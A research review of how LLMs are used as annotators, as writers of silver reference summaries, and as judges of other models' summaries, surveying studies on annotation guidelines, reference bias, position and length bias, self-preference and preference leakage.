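Researchers have started to adapt guidelines written for human annotators so that models can use them better, but the five studies from 2025 and 2026 described here all tested labels rather than summaries. In most of them, a model marked disease names in a text or assigned a category, and the researchers compared its answers with those of human experts.

Studies often find that human annotators know more than their guidelines contain. New annotators usually practice on sample texts and remember the corrections they receive, but these may never be added to the guidelines. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same point about teams that settle difficult cases in discussion. People who have only the written guidelines struggle too. The paper cites a set of political categories for which independent coders, working only from the published instructions,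 reached an agreement of about 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, tried to write down this missing training. They had GPT-4o mark disease names in medical abstracts and scored it with F1, which is 1 if every name, boundary and category is correct:

| Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.36 |
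| Original human guidelines | 0.46 |
| Guidelines revised by GPT-4o after it saw its errors | 0.50 |
| Guidelines revised by a human expert using GPT-4o's error report | 0.58 |

GPT-4o often skipped the word "tumor" because a tumor can be a symptom rather than a disease. The corpus counts it as a disease because its underlying medical vocabulary does.

Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) tested newer models on three medical corpora in a larger follow-up, *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*. Adding the original guidelines raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.46 to 0.73 on the disease corpus, but only from 0.80 to 0.85 on a corpus of chemicals and diseases. Having a model rewrite the guidelines typically added just 0.01 to 0.03. When models had the guidelines, versions that reasoned more before answering did better in every comparison. For a current model, most of the benefit may come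 from simply including the original guidelines.

Expert time helps more when it goes to the hard cases. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six LLMs label what was said in tutoring sessions, using an early draft of the instructions. Experts then labeled cases where the models disagreed and explained their reasons, and an LLM used the explanations to revise the draft. Models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time with the revised instructions, compared with 57.8% with instructions that two experts had developed over six months. Two fully automatic revision methods, however, made the original draft worse.

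A high score doesn't prove that a model is following the written rules. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by attaching definitions to the wrong labels, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". In reports of protests, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral followed the new definitions 11% of the time and kept to the original labels 56% of the time. It also preferred the original labels on two other political datasets. The models tested followed the changed definitions much more often when labeled examples in the prompt matched them. These were mostly small open models, so larger ones may behave differently.

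Similarly, a model told to write summaries formally, as an outside observer, might have done so without the instruction. A researcher could test this by reversing a rule, for instance by asking for the customer's viewpoint instead of an observer's, and checking whether the summaries change. The effect of rewritten guidelines would be harder to measure for summaries than for labels, because a summary has no single correct answer. Ratings for each rule, like those for DECODA, would measure this effect better than ROUGE.

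### What a prompt can fix

Length is the easiest feature to control, with a word limit and, if necessary, a second request to shorten the text. Models also follow format instructions well. GPT-4's long DECODA summaries followed the order of the guidelines, from the main issue to the resolution. The evidence on viewpoint is mixed. GPT-4 can write as an observer and mention both the customer and the agent, but it often told only one speaker's side of a DialogSum conversation.

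A prompt can also get a particular kind of fact into the summary, as the DECODA ratings for resolution show. Choosing well among the content the prompt doesn't mention is a different skill. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how 13 models make this choice. Each model summarized medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The researchers checked which questions about the source could be answered from each summary. If a model's summaries of a drug trial named the condition at 10 words but gave the study design only at 100, the model evidently gave priority to the condition.

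The models' priorities hardly changed from one run to the next, but they matched human priorities poorly. When experts rated the importance of the same questions, the average correlation with the models' choices was 0.24. For GPT-4o it was 0.25, barely above the 0.22 for summaries made of randomly chosen sentences. The experts often disagreed with one another too, with correlations from 0.16 for astrophysics papers to 0.60 for meetings. They also rated questions instead of writing summaries, and people may not include exactly what they say is important. The prompts specified only a length, which left the choice of content to the model, so the study didn't test whether better instructions would help. The paper recommends telling models explicitly what to prioritize.

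Guidelines seem less likely to improve faithfulness. In the DECODA ratings, both GPT models scored slightly lower on faithfulness when given the guidelines, though with 20 calls the differences are too small to mean much. In the 2026 reader study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, better prompts narrowed the human lead on faithfulness but did not close it. Most models overgeneralized more when explicitly prompted for accuracy in Peters and Chin-Yee's main comparison. Guidelines can prohibit adding anything to the source, but someone still has to compare the summary with the source to check for additions.

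## Using silver summaries to score other systems

A silver reference is good enough for scoring if it leads a metric to rank systems in much the same order as people would, even if it falls short of the best human writing. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* tested this on news articles and found that silver references did much better than the references supplied with the datasets. But the supplied references were poor, and many of the systems in the test were old.

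### Silver references against found ones

The test used three sets of human ratings, Zhang and colleagues' for CNN/DailyMail and for XSum, and those in SummEval. The team used each metric to score the rated summaries against the original references, then against two-sentence summaries by Qwen1.5-72B and Llama2-70B, two open models with about 70 billion parameters each. They then computed Kendall's tau between each metric's ranking of the systems and the human ranking. The table shows averages over the three sets. BLEURT is a neural metric trained on human ratings.

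| Metric | Human rating | Original references | Qwen references | Llama 2 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Relevance | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| BERTScore | Relevance | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BLEURT | Relevance | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L | Coherence | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore | Coherence | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| BLEURT | Coherence | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.43 means that the metric and the raters rank 71% of the pairs of systems in the same order, and a tau of 0.74 means that they do so for 87% of the pairs.

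The biggest improvement was on XSum, where BERTScore's correlation with relevance rose from 0.22 to 0.63 with Qwen's references and 0.66 with Llama 2's. But XSum was also the exception on coherence, where ROUGE-L's correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.50 and 0.37 respectively, and the other two metrics also did worse. This may be because the original XSum references are single sentences. A one-sentence summary has little room to be incoherent, so resembling one may have happened to be a good sign of coherence.

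The team also ran their own small check, in which six annotators rated the relevance of summaries that five small models wrote of 20 BBC articles. BERTScore ranked the models in the same order as the average ratings. Most of the models were easy to tell apart, with average ratings from 1.37 to 4.23, but the top two differed by only 0.03 points, and three annotators preferred one while three preferred the other.

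### How much of the gain comes from poor references

The experiment compared silver references only with found ones, which readers had already rated below most systems' summaries, so it doesn't show whether silver references would also beat summaries that people wrote as references. SummEval's ten crowd-written summaries per article would have allowed that comparison.

*References Matter* scored the original CNN/DailyMail highlights as if they were a system's output, using those ten crowd-written summaries as references. On word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE, the highlights scored lower than every system in all but one case, but their BERTScores were close to those of the LLMs' summaries. This suggests that the highlights differ from ordinary summaries more in wording than in meaning, which is a particular problem for ROUGE.

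Zhang and colleagues also found that metrics agree better with human preferences when the references are well written, so references by any competent writer, human or model, would probably have produced some of the gain seen with silver references.

### When the scored systems are as good as the reference

A reference can separate good summaries from bad ones only if it is good itself. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) explain in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that when a system outperforms a machine-written reference, the metric penalizes it for every difference from the reference, even though those differences are improvements.

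This was probably a minor problem in the validation experiment, because the SummEval systems date from 2017 to 2019 and a 70-billion-parameter model writes much better summaries than most of them. When a researcher compares current models, the model writing the references doesn't have that advantage, especially if it is one of the models being compared or an older one.

Dai and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of models trained for summarization, even though GPT-3's got much lower metric scores.

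Machine translation has better data on this problem because annotators at WMT, its annual evaluation, mark errors in human reference translations as well as in systems' output. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compared the rankings over three years. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference ranked first for five of six language pairs. In 2024, at least one system ranked above it for all three pairs.

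Kim and colleagues also deliberately put errors into references, for example by replacing a name with another of the same kind, an error that silver summaries can contain too. Among nine translation systems, the wrong names reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems. With BERTScore, translations scored higher against the reference with the wrong name than against the correct one in 95% of cases.

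### How rankings change with the reference

Even good references can produce different rankings of the same systems. *References Matter* measured this with human references only. It picked one reference per document at random, ranked the systems, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the average Kendall's tau across all pairs of rankings. METEOR is an older metric that also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

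| Metric | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC 2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On SummEval, metrics that allow for differences in wording were much steadier than ROUGE. A common version of ROUGE, which keeps the best match among several references, needed five to ten references to be as steady as BERTScore with one. On DUC, almost any reference gave the same ranking, possibly because the summaries are at most 75 characters long.

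On GUMSum, where BERTScore did poorly, the four LLMs scored between 90.17 and 90.40 with all five references, so a tiny change could reorder them. With only four systems, reversing a single pair also lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. The poor result therefore illustrates the risk of comparing a few similar models and is not a general verdict on BERTScore.

ROUGE and BERTScore also disagreed about which of these models was best. ROUGE-1 put GPT-4o first, and BERTScore put it last.

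The choice of reference matters so much because human summaries differ from one another more than system summaries do. When each human summary in SummEval was scored against the other human summaries of the same article, the best and worst ROUGE-1 scores for an article were about 35 points apart on average. The gap was under 20 points for the systems' summaries, and much smaller for the LLMs alone.

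The metrics also had little or no correlation with human ratings of individual summaries. The correlations were lower for the LLM summaries in GUMSum than for the older systems in SummEval. Adding references helped on SummEval but not on GUMSum. These results are consistent with the tau of 0.74 in the news experiment, because that is a system-level figure, but they mean that a metric score is very weak evidence of whether a particular LLM summary is good.

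System rankings might change less from one silver reference to another than from one human reference to another, because summaries by different LLMs are more alike than summaries by different people. This stability would be misleading if the models all left out the same kinds of facts, because a system that included those facts would lose points whichever silver reference was used.

### Rewriting one human reference ten ways

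Another approach is to keep the human reference and have a model reword it. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, gave GPT-3.5 ten instructions, such as changing the sentence structure or using synonyms, to produce ten new versions of each reference. They scored each output against the original reference and the ten new versions, and kept the highest score.

In the paper's opening example, the human reference is "The apple is my most loved fruit but the banana is her most loved," and the system output is "My favorite fruit is apple, while hers beloved is banana." On BLEU, a word-overlap metric from translation, the output scored 0.014 against the human reference alone and 0.251 with three rewritten versions of the reference added.

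On SummEval, the extra references brought metric scores closer to human ratings for almost every combination of metric and quality. They also helped an LLM judge. In translation, metrics that already allow for different wording gained less. The share of system pairs ranked in the same order as in the human ranking rose from 71.5% to 77.7% with BLEU and from 77.4% to 82.1% with BERTScore, but stayed at 84.7% with BLEURT.

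The results also depended on the model and the scoring rule. Over six translation metrics, GPT-3.5's versions added 3.0 percentage points on average, while Llama 2 70B's added 1.1. For individual Chinese-to-English translations, averaging the scores instead of keeping the highest gave worse agreement with people than using a single reference. Tang and colleagues suggest that more than about 20 versions may not be worth the cost.

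The rewriting sometimes changed the meaning, as when "Is there a way to punish him?" became "Was there a way to punish him?" A second GPT-3.5 model classified 94.6% of the versions as keeping the original meaning. Removing the others made almost no difference, probably because a poor version rarely gives the highest score.

This method leaves the choice of content to a person, which is an advantage over a fully silver reference. But the ten new versions only reword that person's summary, so they all omit any important fact the person left out, and they don't reflect other reasonable choices of content.

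*References Matter* also objects that LLM text has its own patterns, so ten versions by one model may favor systems that write like that model. The SummEval results can't show whether this happens, since all the rated systems were built before GPT-3.5. Keeping only the highest score could make the problem worse, because a related system needs to resemble just one of the eleven references.

### How a related model gains an advantage

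Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may choose similar facts and phrases. Suppose an article reports that a library will close in June because repairs cost too much. Three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have a large model that writes a reference:

- **Alder Large:** "The council voted to close the library in June, citing rising repair costs."
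- **Birch Large:** "The library will shut in June because the council cannot afford repairs."
- **Cedar Large:** "High repair bills will force the library to close in June."

A researcher wants to compare two smaller models:

- **Alder Small:** "The council voted to close the library in July, citing rising staff costs."
- **Birch Small:** "The library will shut in June because repairs have become too expensive."

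Alder Small gets both the month and the reason wrong, while Birch Small is accurate. Their ROUGE-1 scores depend on who wrote the reference:

| Reference writer | Alder Small | Birch Small |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Large | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Birch Large | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Cedar Large | 0.42 | 0.43 |

With Alder's reference, the wrong summary scores much higher because 11 of its 13 words match, while Birch Small's summary has only four matching words. BERTScore would give Birch Small more credit for "shut", but it might also treat "July" as close to "June".

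Comparing only one sentence exaggerates the effect, but a larger test set wouldn't necessarily remove it. Chance matches average out over hundreds of articles, but a related model still scores higher every time it shares a habit with the model that wrote the references, such as opening with who made a decision.

*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* found hints of such an effect but no clear case. On XSum, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini beat Llama 3.2 3B by 74.7 to 74.4 on BERTScore with Qwen's references, but Llama 3.2 led by 75.3 to 75.1 with Llama 2's. The two models also switched order on CNN/DailyMail. But when Llama 2's references replaced Qwen's, Google's Gemma, which isn't a Llama model, gained more than Llama 3.2 on both datasets. Most models scored higher with Llama 2's references, so those references may just have been easier to match.

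The paper's comparison of small and large models is harder to trust, because it used only Llama 2's references. Llama 3 70B scored highest, at 76.1, followed by Llama 3.2 3B at 75.0. Qwen2 72B, which is more than 20 times the size of Llama 3.2 3B, scored 73.8. The paper takes results like this as evidence that small models can match large ones. That may be true, but its human raters didn't assess the large models, so the small Llama may have scored well partly because its summaries resembled Llama 2's. Qwen2 72B also wrote longer summaries, at 86 words against 70.

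Similarity to a machine-written reference may not always distort rankings. Deutsch and colleagues discuss an earlier translation study of a metric that relies on a translation model. That study found no sign that the metric ranked systems too high because their output resembled the model's own translations.

### Using several writers or excluding relatives

The usual remedies are to collect references from several models and to exclude models related to the systems being scored. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* used references from two models and averaged the resulting scores in its main comparison, partly because models in the same series might produce similar text. A survey, *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), describes machine-written references as written by models other than the one being evaluated. It also warns that the quality of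 these references limits the quality of the evaluation.

Using references from more models can reduce the advantage a system gets from a related model's reference without removing it. In the library example, averaging the scores from all three references still leaves the wrong summary ahead, by 0.55 to 0.47, and so does taking each system's highest score, by 0.85 to 0.67. Using only the reference from Cedar, which is unrelated to the scored systems, puts the accurate summary narrowly ahead.

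No published study seems to test either remedy directly for summarization. The closest evidence comes from the 2026 WMT translation evaluation, where ten of the language pairs had no human references. For *In the Blind* (2026), Kanojia, Lo and colleagues had seven models translate 3,277 documents, then used automatic quality scores to choose one translation of each document as its reference.

Some of the passages also had a human translation, so the team could compare the two kinds of reference. They used each kind to rank 30 systems with chrF, a metric that counts shared runs of characters, and compared the rankings with human ratings. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.83 with the machine-written references and 0.82 with the human ones, so references from a mixed group of models worked as well as human references for ranking systems overall.

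However, GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score against the machine-written references but placed eighth in the human ratings. It had written 23% of those references, which may have helped its score, though it might have scored well against human references too. A high overall correlation doesn't guarantee that each system is ranked correctly. If 30 systems are mostly in the right order, tau stays high even when the one a researcher cares about is ranked seven places too high.

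Kanojia and colleagues took two precautions that summarization researchers could copy. No model wrote more than a quarter of the references, and the team published the origin of each reference, so anyone can remove those written by GPT-5.5 and rank the systems again.

Several models can also make the same mistakes. One of the team's selection methods favored translations that resembled other leading candidates. For dozens of documents, it chose text in the wrong language, such as Russian instead of Kazakh. The team suggests that when several models made the same mistake, the similarity of their outputs made the method more likely to choose one of them. The same problem could occur with summaries if several models misread a passage in the same way.

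Excluding a model family can weaken the references, because the models that write the best ones are often those that researchers most want to test. In the translation study, human raters scored references on a scale of 0 to 100. References from the leading commercial models scored within two points of the strongest systems, while those from open models built for translation were 14 to 17 points behind. Removing the commercial models would have avoided one source of bias but left much weaker references.

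Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied model-written test questions and judges rather than references, but their results in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* suggest when the bias may matter most. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts for one another to translate. Each did slightly better on its own texts, even when an independent metric scored the translations. The effect appeared in languages the models know less well, such as Bemba and Aymara, and was close to zero when the texts were in English. Selecting the most varied texts reduced the effect.

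The three models also ranked much weaker open models consistently, with one exception, but the bias remained substantial when they ranked one another. If the same holds for references, a strong model can safely write the references for a comparison of much smaller models, at least in English, but a comparison of leading models would be riskier. LLM judges can add another bias because GPT and Claude judges tend to favor models from their own families, according to *Play Favorites* (2025).

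A researcher can check whether silver references favor systems related to the model that wrote them by leaving out one reference writer at a time and ranking the systems again. If a system drops only when a related model's references are left out, the original ranking probably favored it. The check takes little work, but researchers still need human ratings to decide which ranking is right. Even a small sample of ratings can help correct the silver scores.

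## Where LLM judges of other LLMs go wrong

An LLM judge can score a summary without a reference, so it avoids the problems of silver references, but it has its own failings. Several appeared in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which used LLMs both to write training summaries and to judge the models trained on them.

### A small model that GPT-4 ranked above GPT-3.5

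The team trained BART, a summarization model with about 350 million parameters, on CNN/DailyMail articles paired with LLM summaries instead of the original highlights. For the most successful versions, an LLM or a similarity metric also ranked several candidate summaries of each article, and the team trained BART to assign higher probabilities to the higher-ranked ones.

GPT-4 preferred summaries by a BART model trained on about 280,000 Llama 2 summaries to those by GPT-3.5. The paper's authors then compared the two models on 50 articles, acting as expert readers. They rated GPT-3.5 at least as good overall on 28 articles and BART at least as good on 25, which is close to a tie. But GPT-3.5 led by 34 to 22 on salience, the choice of important content, and GPT-4's overall preference did not reflect that gap.

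The experts' comparison also showed how much the silver training data had helped. The BART model trained on the original highlights matched or beat GPT-3.5 on only 2 of the 50 articles.

Excluding ties, GPT-4 reversed 51% of its verdicts when the order of the two summaries was swapped, about as often as a judge choosing at random would. It chose the summary shown second 74% of the time.

The human verdicts were inconsistent too. The experts agreed with one another 55% of the time, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.044, barely above chance. Agreement with the experts' majority verdict was 0.105 for GPT-4, 0.062 for a single crowd worker and 0.166 for the majority of three crowd workers. No judge can closely match experts who agree this little, so these figures are weak evidence about GPT-4. The reversed verdicts are stronger evidence because they reveal mistakes without human labels.

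### Order and length

Swapping the order of two summaries can't change which one is better, so a judge that reverses its verdict after the swap must be wrong at least once. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to newer judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four open models summarized 200 Guardian science articles, and four judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders.

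The table shows how often the judge's verdict depended on the order of the two summaries. With "forced choice", the judge had to pick an overall winner. With "analysis and ties", it wrote an analysis of each summary, then compared the two on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, and could call a tie on any of them.

| Judge | Forced choice, article first | Forced choice, summaries first | Analysis and ties, article first | Analysis and ties, summaries first |
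|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 46% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 27% | 49% | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25% | 24% | 11% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% | 33% | 18% | 13% |

The position that judges favored changed with the layout of the prompt. In seven of the eight forced-choice settings, they tended to favor the summary next to the article. DeepSeek chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of the pairs when the article came first, and the second summary in both orders for 26% when the article came last. Researchers therefore have to run every pair in both orders, because they can't correct for order by assuming that judges always favor the first summary.

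Allowing ties made the judges' overall preferences less consistent in six of the eight settings, often because a judge called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. Combining ties with a written analysis made the verdicts much more consistent, but the judges then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons and called a tie both times in more than half. A tie may well be the right answer for such similar summaries, but Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings to check this.

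Length mattered even more before the team controlled it. In the models' first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the team had the models revise their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, the longer summary won 57%.

Some LLM judges favor longer responses even when the extra text is filler, although preferring a longer summary can be reasonable if it contains more of the important facts. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), which used pairs in which one response had extra filler, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the longer response, with bias scores of +0.44 and +0.40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter one at −0.12. Because length bias differs from judge to judge, a correction that suits one may be wrong for another.

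### Machine-written text and predictable wording

Small judges often choose a machine-written summary over a human one, especially when the two share little wording. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 94,000 judgments from nine models. Eight have between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and the ninth is GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. The team chose articles from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum whose human summaries were 95 to 105 words long, and asked models for 100-word summaries. A judge's choice counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two summaries was reversed.

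Every judge except the smallest chose the machine summary more often as its overlap with the human summary fell, even when a model with only 1 billion parameters had written it. The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. When the two summaries were very similar, the judges mostly picked the same position again after the order was swapped, which counted as a tie.

The paper describes this pattern as a bias, but a fair judge could produce some of it. Many of the summaries with the most overlap were rewrites of the human text that deliberately kept its long phrases, so the two versions differed little. Where overlap was low, the machine summary may often have been better, since readers have rated CNN/DailyMail's highlights below model summaries. Fang and colleagues had no human ratings of the same pairs, so they couldn't separate bias from sound judgment. Not all judges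 prefer machine text, either. In the 2026 reader study, the larger LLM judges favored the human summaries.

An older study suggests one reason a judge might favor machine text. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) measured the perplexity of the summaries in SummEval. Perplexity is low when a language model can easily predict each next word. The table shows the average perplexity of the summaries at each coherence rating from 2 to 5.

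| Coherence rating | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

Predictable summaries got somewhat better ratings from the experts and much better ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also tended to give lower ratings when the source article was less predictable, but the experts did not. These correlations don't prove that predictable wording caused the high ratings. But if it did, human writers would be at a disadvantage, because their summaries tend to have a more varied vocabulary.

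The same study found that when GPT-4 rated several qualities in a single response, its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for the human scores. The second score added almost no information, so a researcher who wants separate scores should ask for each one separately. GPT-4's repeated ratings also agreed with one another less (an alpha of 0.59) than the ratings of different human experts did (0.66). The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the exact figures are now of historical interest.

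### Self-preference

Some LLM judges overrate their own summaries, but others underrate them. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, introduced MSumBench, a benchmark with 150 documents of six kinds and summaries in English and Chinese. They compared the score each judge gave its own summaries with the average score from the other judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries above that average, while Llama 3.1 70B scored its own below it.

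*MemoryCD* (2026) provides a clearer example. Three models summarized product reviews in the style of particular users, and each model then scored all the summaries from 1 to 10 by comparing them with what the users had actually written.

| Summaries by | GPT-5 as judge | Claude 4 Sonnet as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Average without own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.20 |
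| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.7 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 5.65 |

Each of the three judges ranked its own summaries first, and at most one of them can be right. The paper recommends averaging the three judges' scores. Leaving out each model's score for itself gives the same ranking here and is safer, because it doesn't rely on the judges' biases canceling out.

Zarei and colleagues found no self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, the only model in their study that both wrote and judged summaries. It gave its own summaries a win rate within 1.5 points of the rate from the other judges. Differences between unrelated models were much larger, so a judge from another company is not automatically neutral. GPT-4o mini gave Qwen's summaries a win rate 13 to 16 points above the other judges' average, while GPT-OSS gave the same summaries a win rate 10 to 15 points below it.

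Some of what looks like self-preference may be guessing. A judge that can't solve a problem may guess when comparing its own wrong answer with a correct one. It will sometimes choose its own, and a simple test would count that as self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, checked for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge chooses the other model's wrong answer as often as its own, it isn't favoring itself.

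The team reran four earlier studies with this check, including one on news summaries. They report that uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, but the abstract defines that figure differently, so the exact share is unclear. Some self-preference remained, particularly in larger models. On a set of general requests, versions of Qwen 2.5 with up to 3 billion parameters showed no excess preference for their own inferior answers, while the 32-billion-parameter version favored its own by 11.9 percentage points. Using a stronger judge may reduce guessing without removing real self-preference.

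An LLM judge can also become biased when it is told who wrote a text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten models from nine developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that labelling a text as the judge's own or as another's biased judgments in both directions. Researchers should remove any names or labels that identify the writer before the judge sees the summaries.

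### When the judge also supplied the training data

Removing names is not enough to prevent bias if a model has learned its style from the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named for the advantage a model gets when the judge is the LLM that wrote the model's training data, or a related LLM. This could easily happen with silver summaries. A researcher might train a small summarizer on GPT-4o's summaries, then ask GPT-4o to compare it with one trained on Gemini's.

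Li and colleagues tested this with answers to general questions rather than summaries. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these student models in pairs.

The leakage score measures how far each judge favors its own student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives the same student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of 50%. If Gemini favors its own student to the same extent, the leakage score is 20%. The next table shows average scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini on two sets of test questions.

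| Relation between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These students had trained directly on the related model's answers, as a summarizer does when it trains on silver summaries. The score fell to 5.2% when the related model only chose the better of two answers for training, and it was slightly negative when the students only saw a few of the related model's answers as examples in the prompt. Mixing in data from other sources reduced the leakage, but the team found no safe threshold.

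Leakage also depended on the models. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the leakage scores were only −0.1% and 1.7%. The method doesn't use human ratings, so it can't show which judge was more accurate. Part of the difference may be that Gemini applies different standards.

The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers. However, a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the training had left recognizable traces. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Changing only the wording reduced the score less.

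The best remedy in the paper requires human labels. In a separate test, GPT-4 as judge wrongly favored related models more often than unrelated ones, by 17.8 points. The gap was 18.3 points with a prompt meant to reduce the bias, and 7.3 after the scores were adjusted using a held-out set of examples.

Preference leakage can't directly explain the BART result, because that model was trained on summaries from Llama 2 and the judge was GPT-4, so a judge can be wrong even about a model it has no obvious connection with.

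### Marking too many errors or too few

Some evaluations ask a judge to mark errors instead of choosing a winner. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) tested this on hotel highlights, short descriptions that an LLM writes from a hotel's listing and reviews. Annotators marked any passage that contradicted the source, took a fact out of context, or added information that wasn't in the source.

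Two sets of crowd annotators marked 320 and 315 errors in 496 highlights. GPT-4o marked 556, often with nonsensical reasons. Gemma 3 marked 178, and o3-mini marked very few, though the ones it marked were accurate. Telling the models to be more lenient and giving them an example of a correct highlight made them mark more errors.

For the hotel company, GPT-4o would mark many good highlights as wrong, while o3-mini would miss most of the bad ones. Checking the total error count isn't enough, because a judge can mark the right number of errors but in the wrong passages.

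The human marks were a poor standard. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks, despite three pilot studies and a bonus for passing. Experts at the company reviewed a sample of the marked passages and found no real error in slightly more than half. The human count that GPT-4o exceeded was therefore probably already too high.

The paper concludes that no model agreed with the annotators as well as the annotators agreed with one another. This is true for long hotel descriptions, but for short ones, GPT-4o's marks overlapped with the two human sets about as much as those sets overlapped with each other (F1 scores of 0.27 and 0.29, against 0.28). The human labels are too unreliable for either result to be much evidence of GPT-4o's accuracy.

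Simple metrics did surprisingly well on a separate set of 120 highlights, each judged by about 20 annotators who had passed an attention check. The share of words a highlight had in common with its source correlated with the annotators' judgments at 0.63. A small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another reached 0.67. Word overlap can't detect a reversed fact, as the bridge example showed, but it takes little compute and is a baseline that an LLM judge should have to beat.

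Human annotators who see an LLM's opinion can copy its errors into their labels. Min and colleagues rechecked an earlier benchmark whose annotators had seen one LLM's opinion and found that 95% of the wrong labels matched that opinion. For MSumBench, they showed annotators arguments both for and against each sentence. In samples that two experts relabeled, the annotators' balanced accuracy was 93%, compared with 80% in the earlier benchmark. The two benchmarks used different texts, so the change in method may not explain the whole gain.

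### Judges that matched human annotators

LLM judges have done much better with narrow questions about content. In *Summary of a Haystack* (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024), an LLM generated sets of about 100 documents that contained known facts, such as a student's recommendation of a particular meditation app. Other models then summarized in bullet points what the documents said about a given subject. The judge decided for each fact whether any bullet covered it fully, partly or not at all.

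GPT-4o's decisions correlated at 0.72 with those of professional annotators, close to the 0.77 between pairs of human annotators. Judging 200 summaries cost $6.90 with GPT-4o and $325 with people.

The team also looked for favoritism by subtracting the human scores from the judges' scores. The table shows the differences, on a scale of 0 to 100, for five of the nine summarizers.

| Summaries by | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
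|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +9.7 | +10.2 | +10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +8.8 | +6.5 | +6.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +5.9 | +3.4 | +4.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +2.7 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.9 | +5.0 | +4.8 |

GPT-4o overrated its own summaries, but the judges from Anthropic and Google overrated them by slightly more. Claude 3 Opus rated Claude models less generously than it rated most others. Laban and colleagues reasonably conclude that the judges did not favor models from their own family. They also found almost no link between the length of a summary's bullets and how much a judge overrated the summary.

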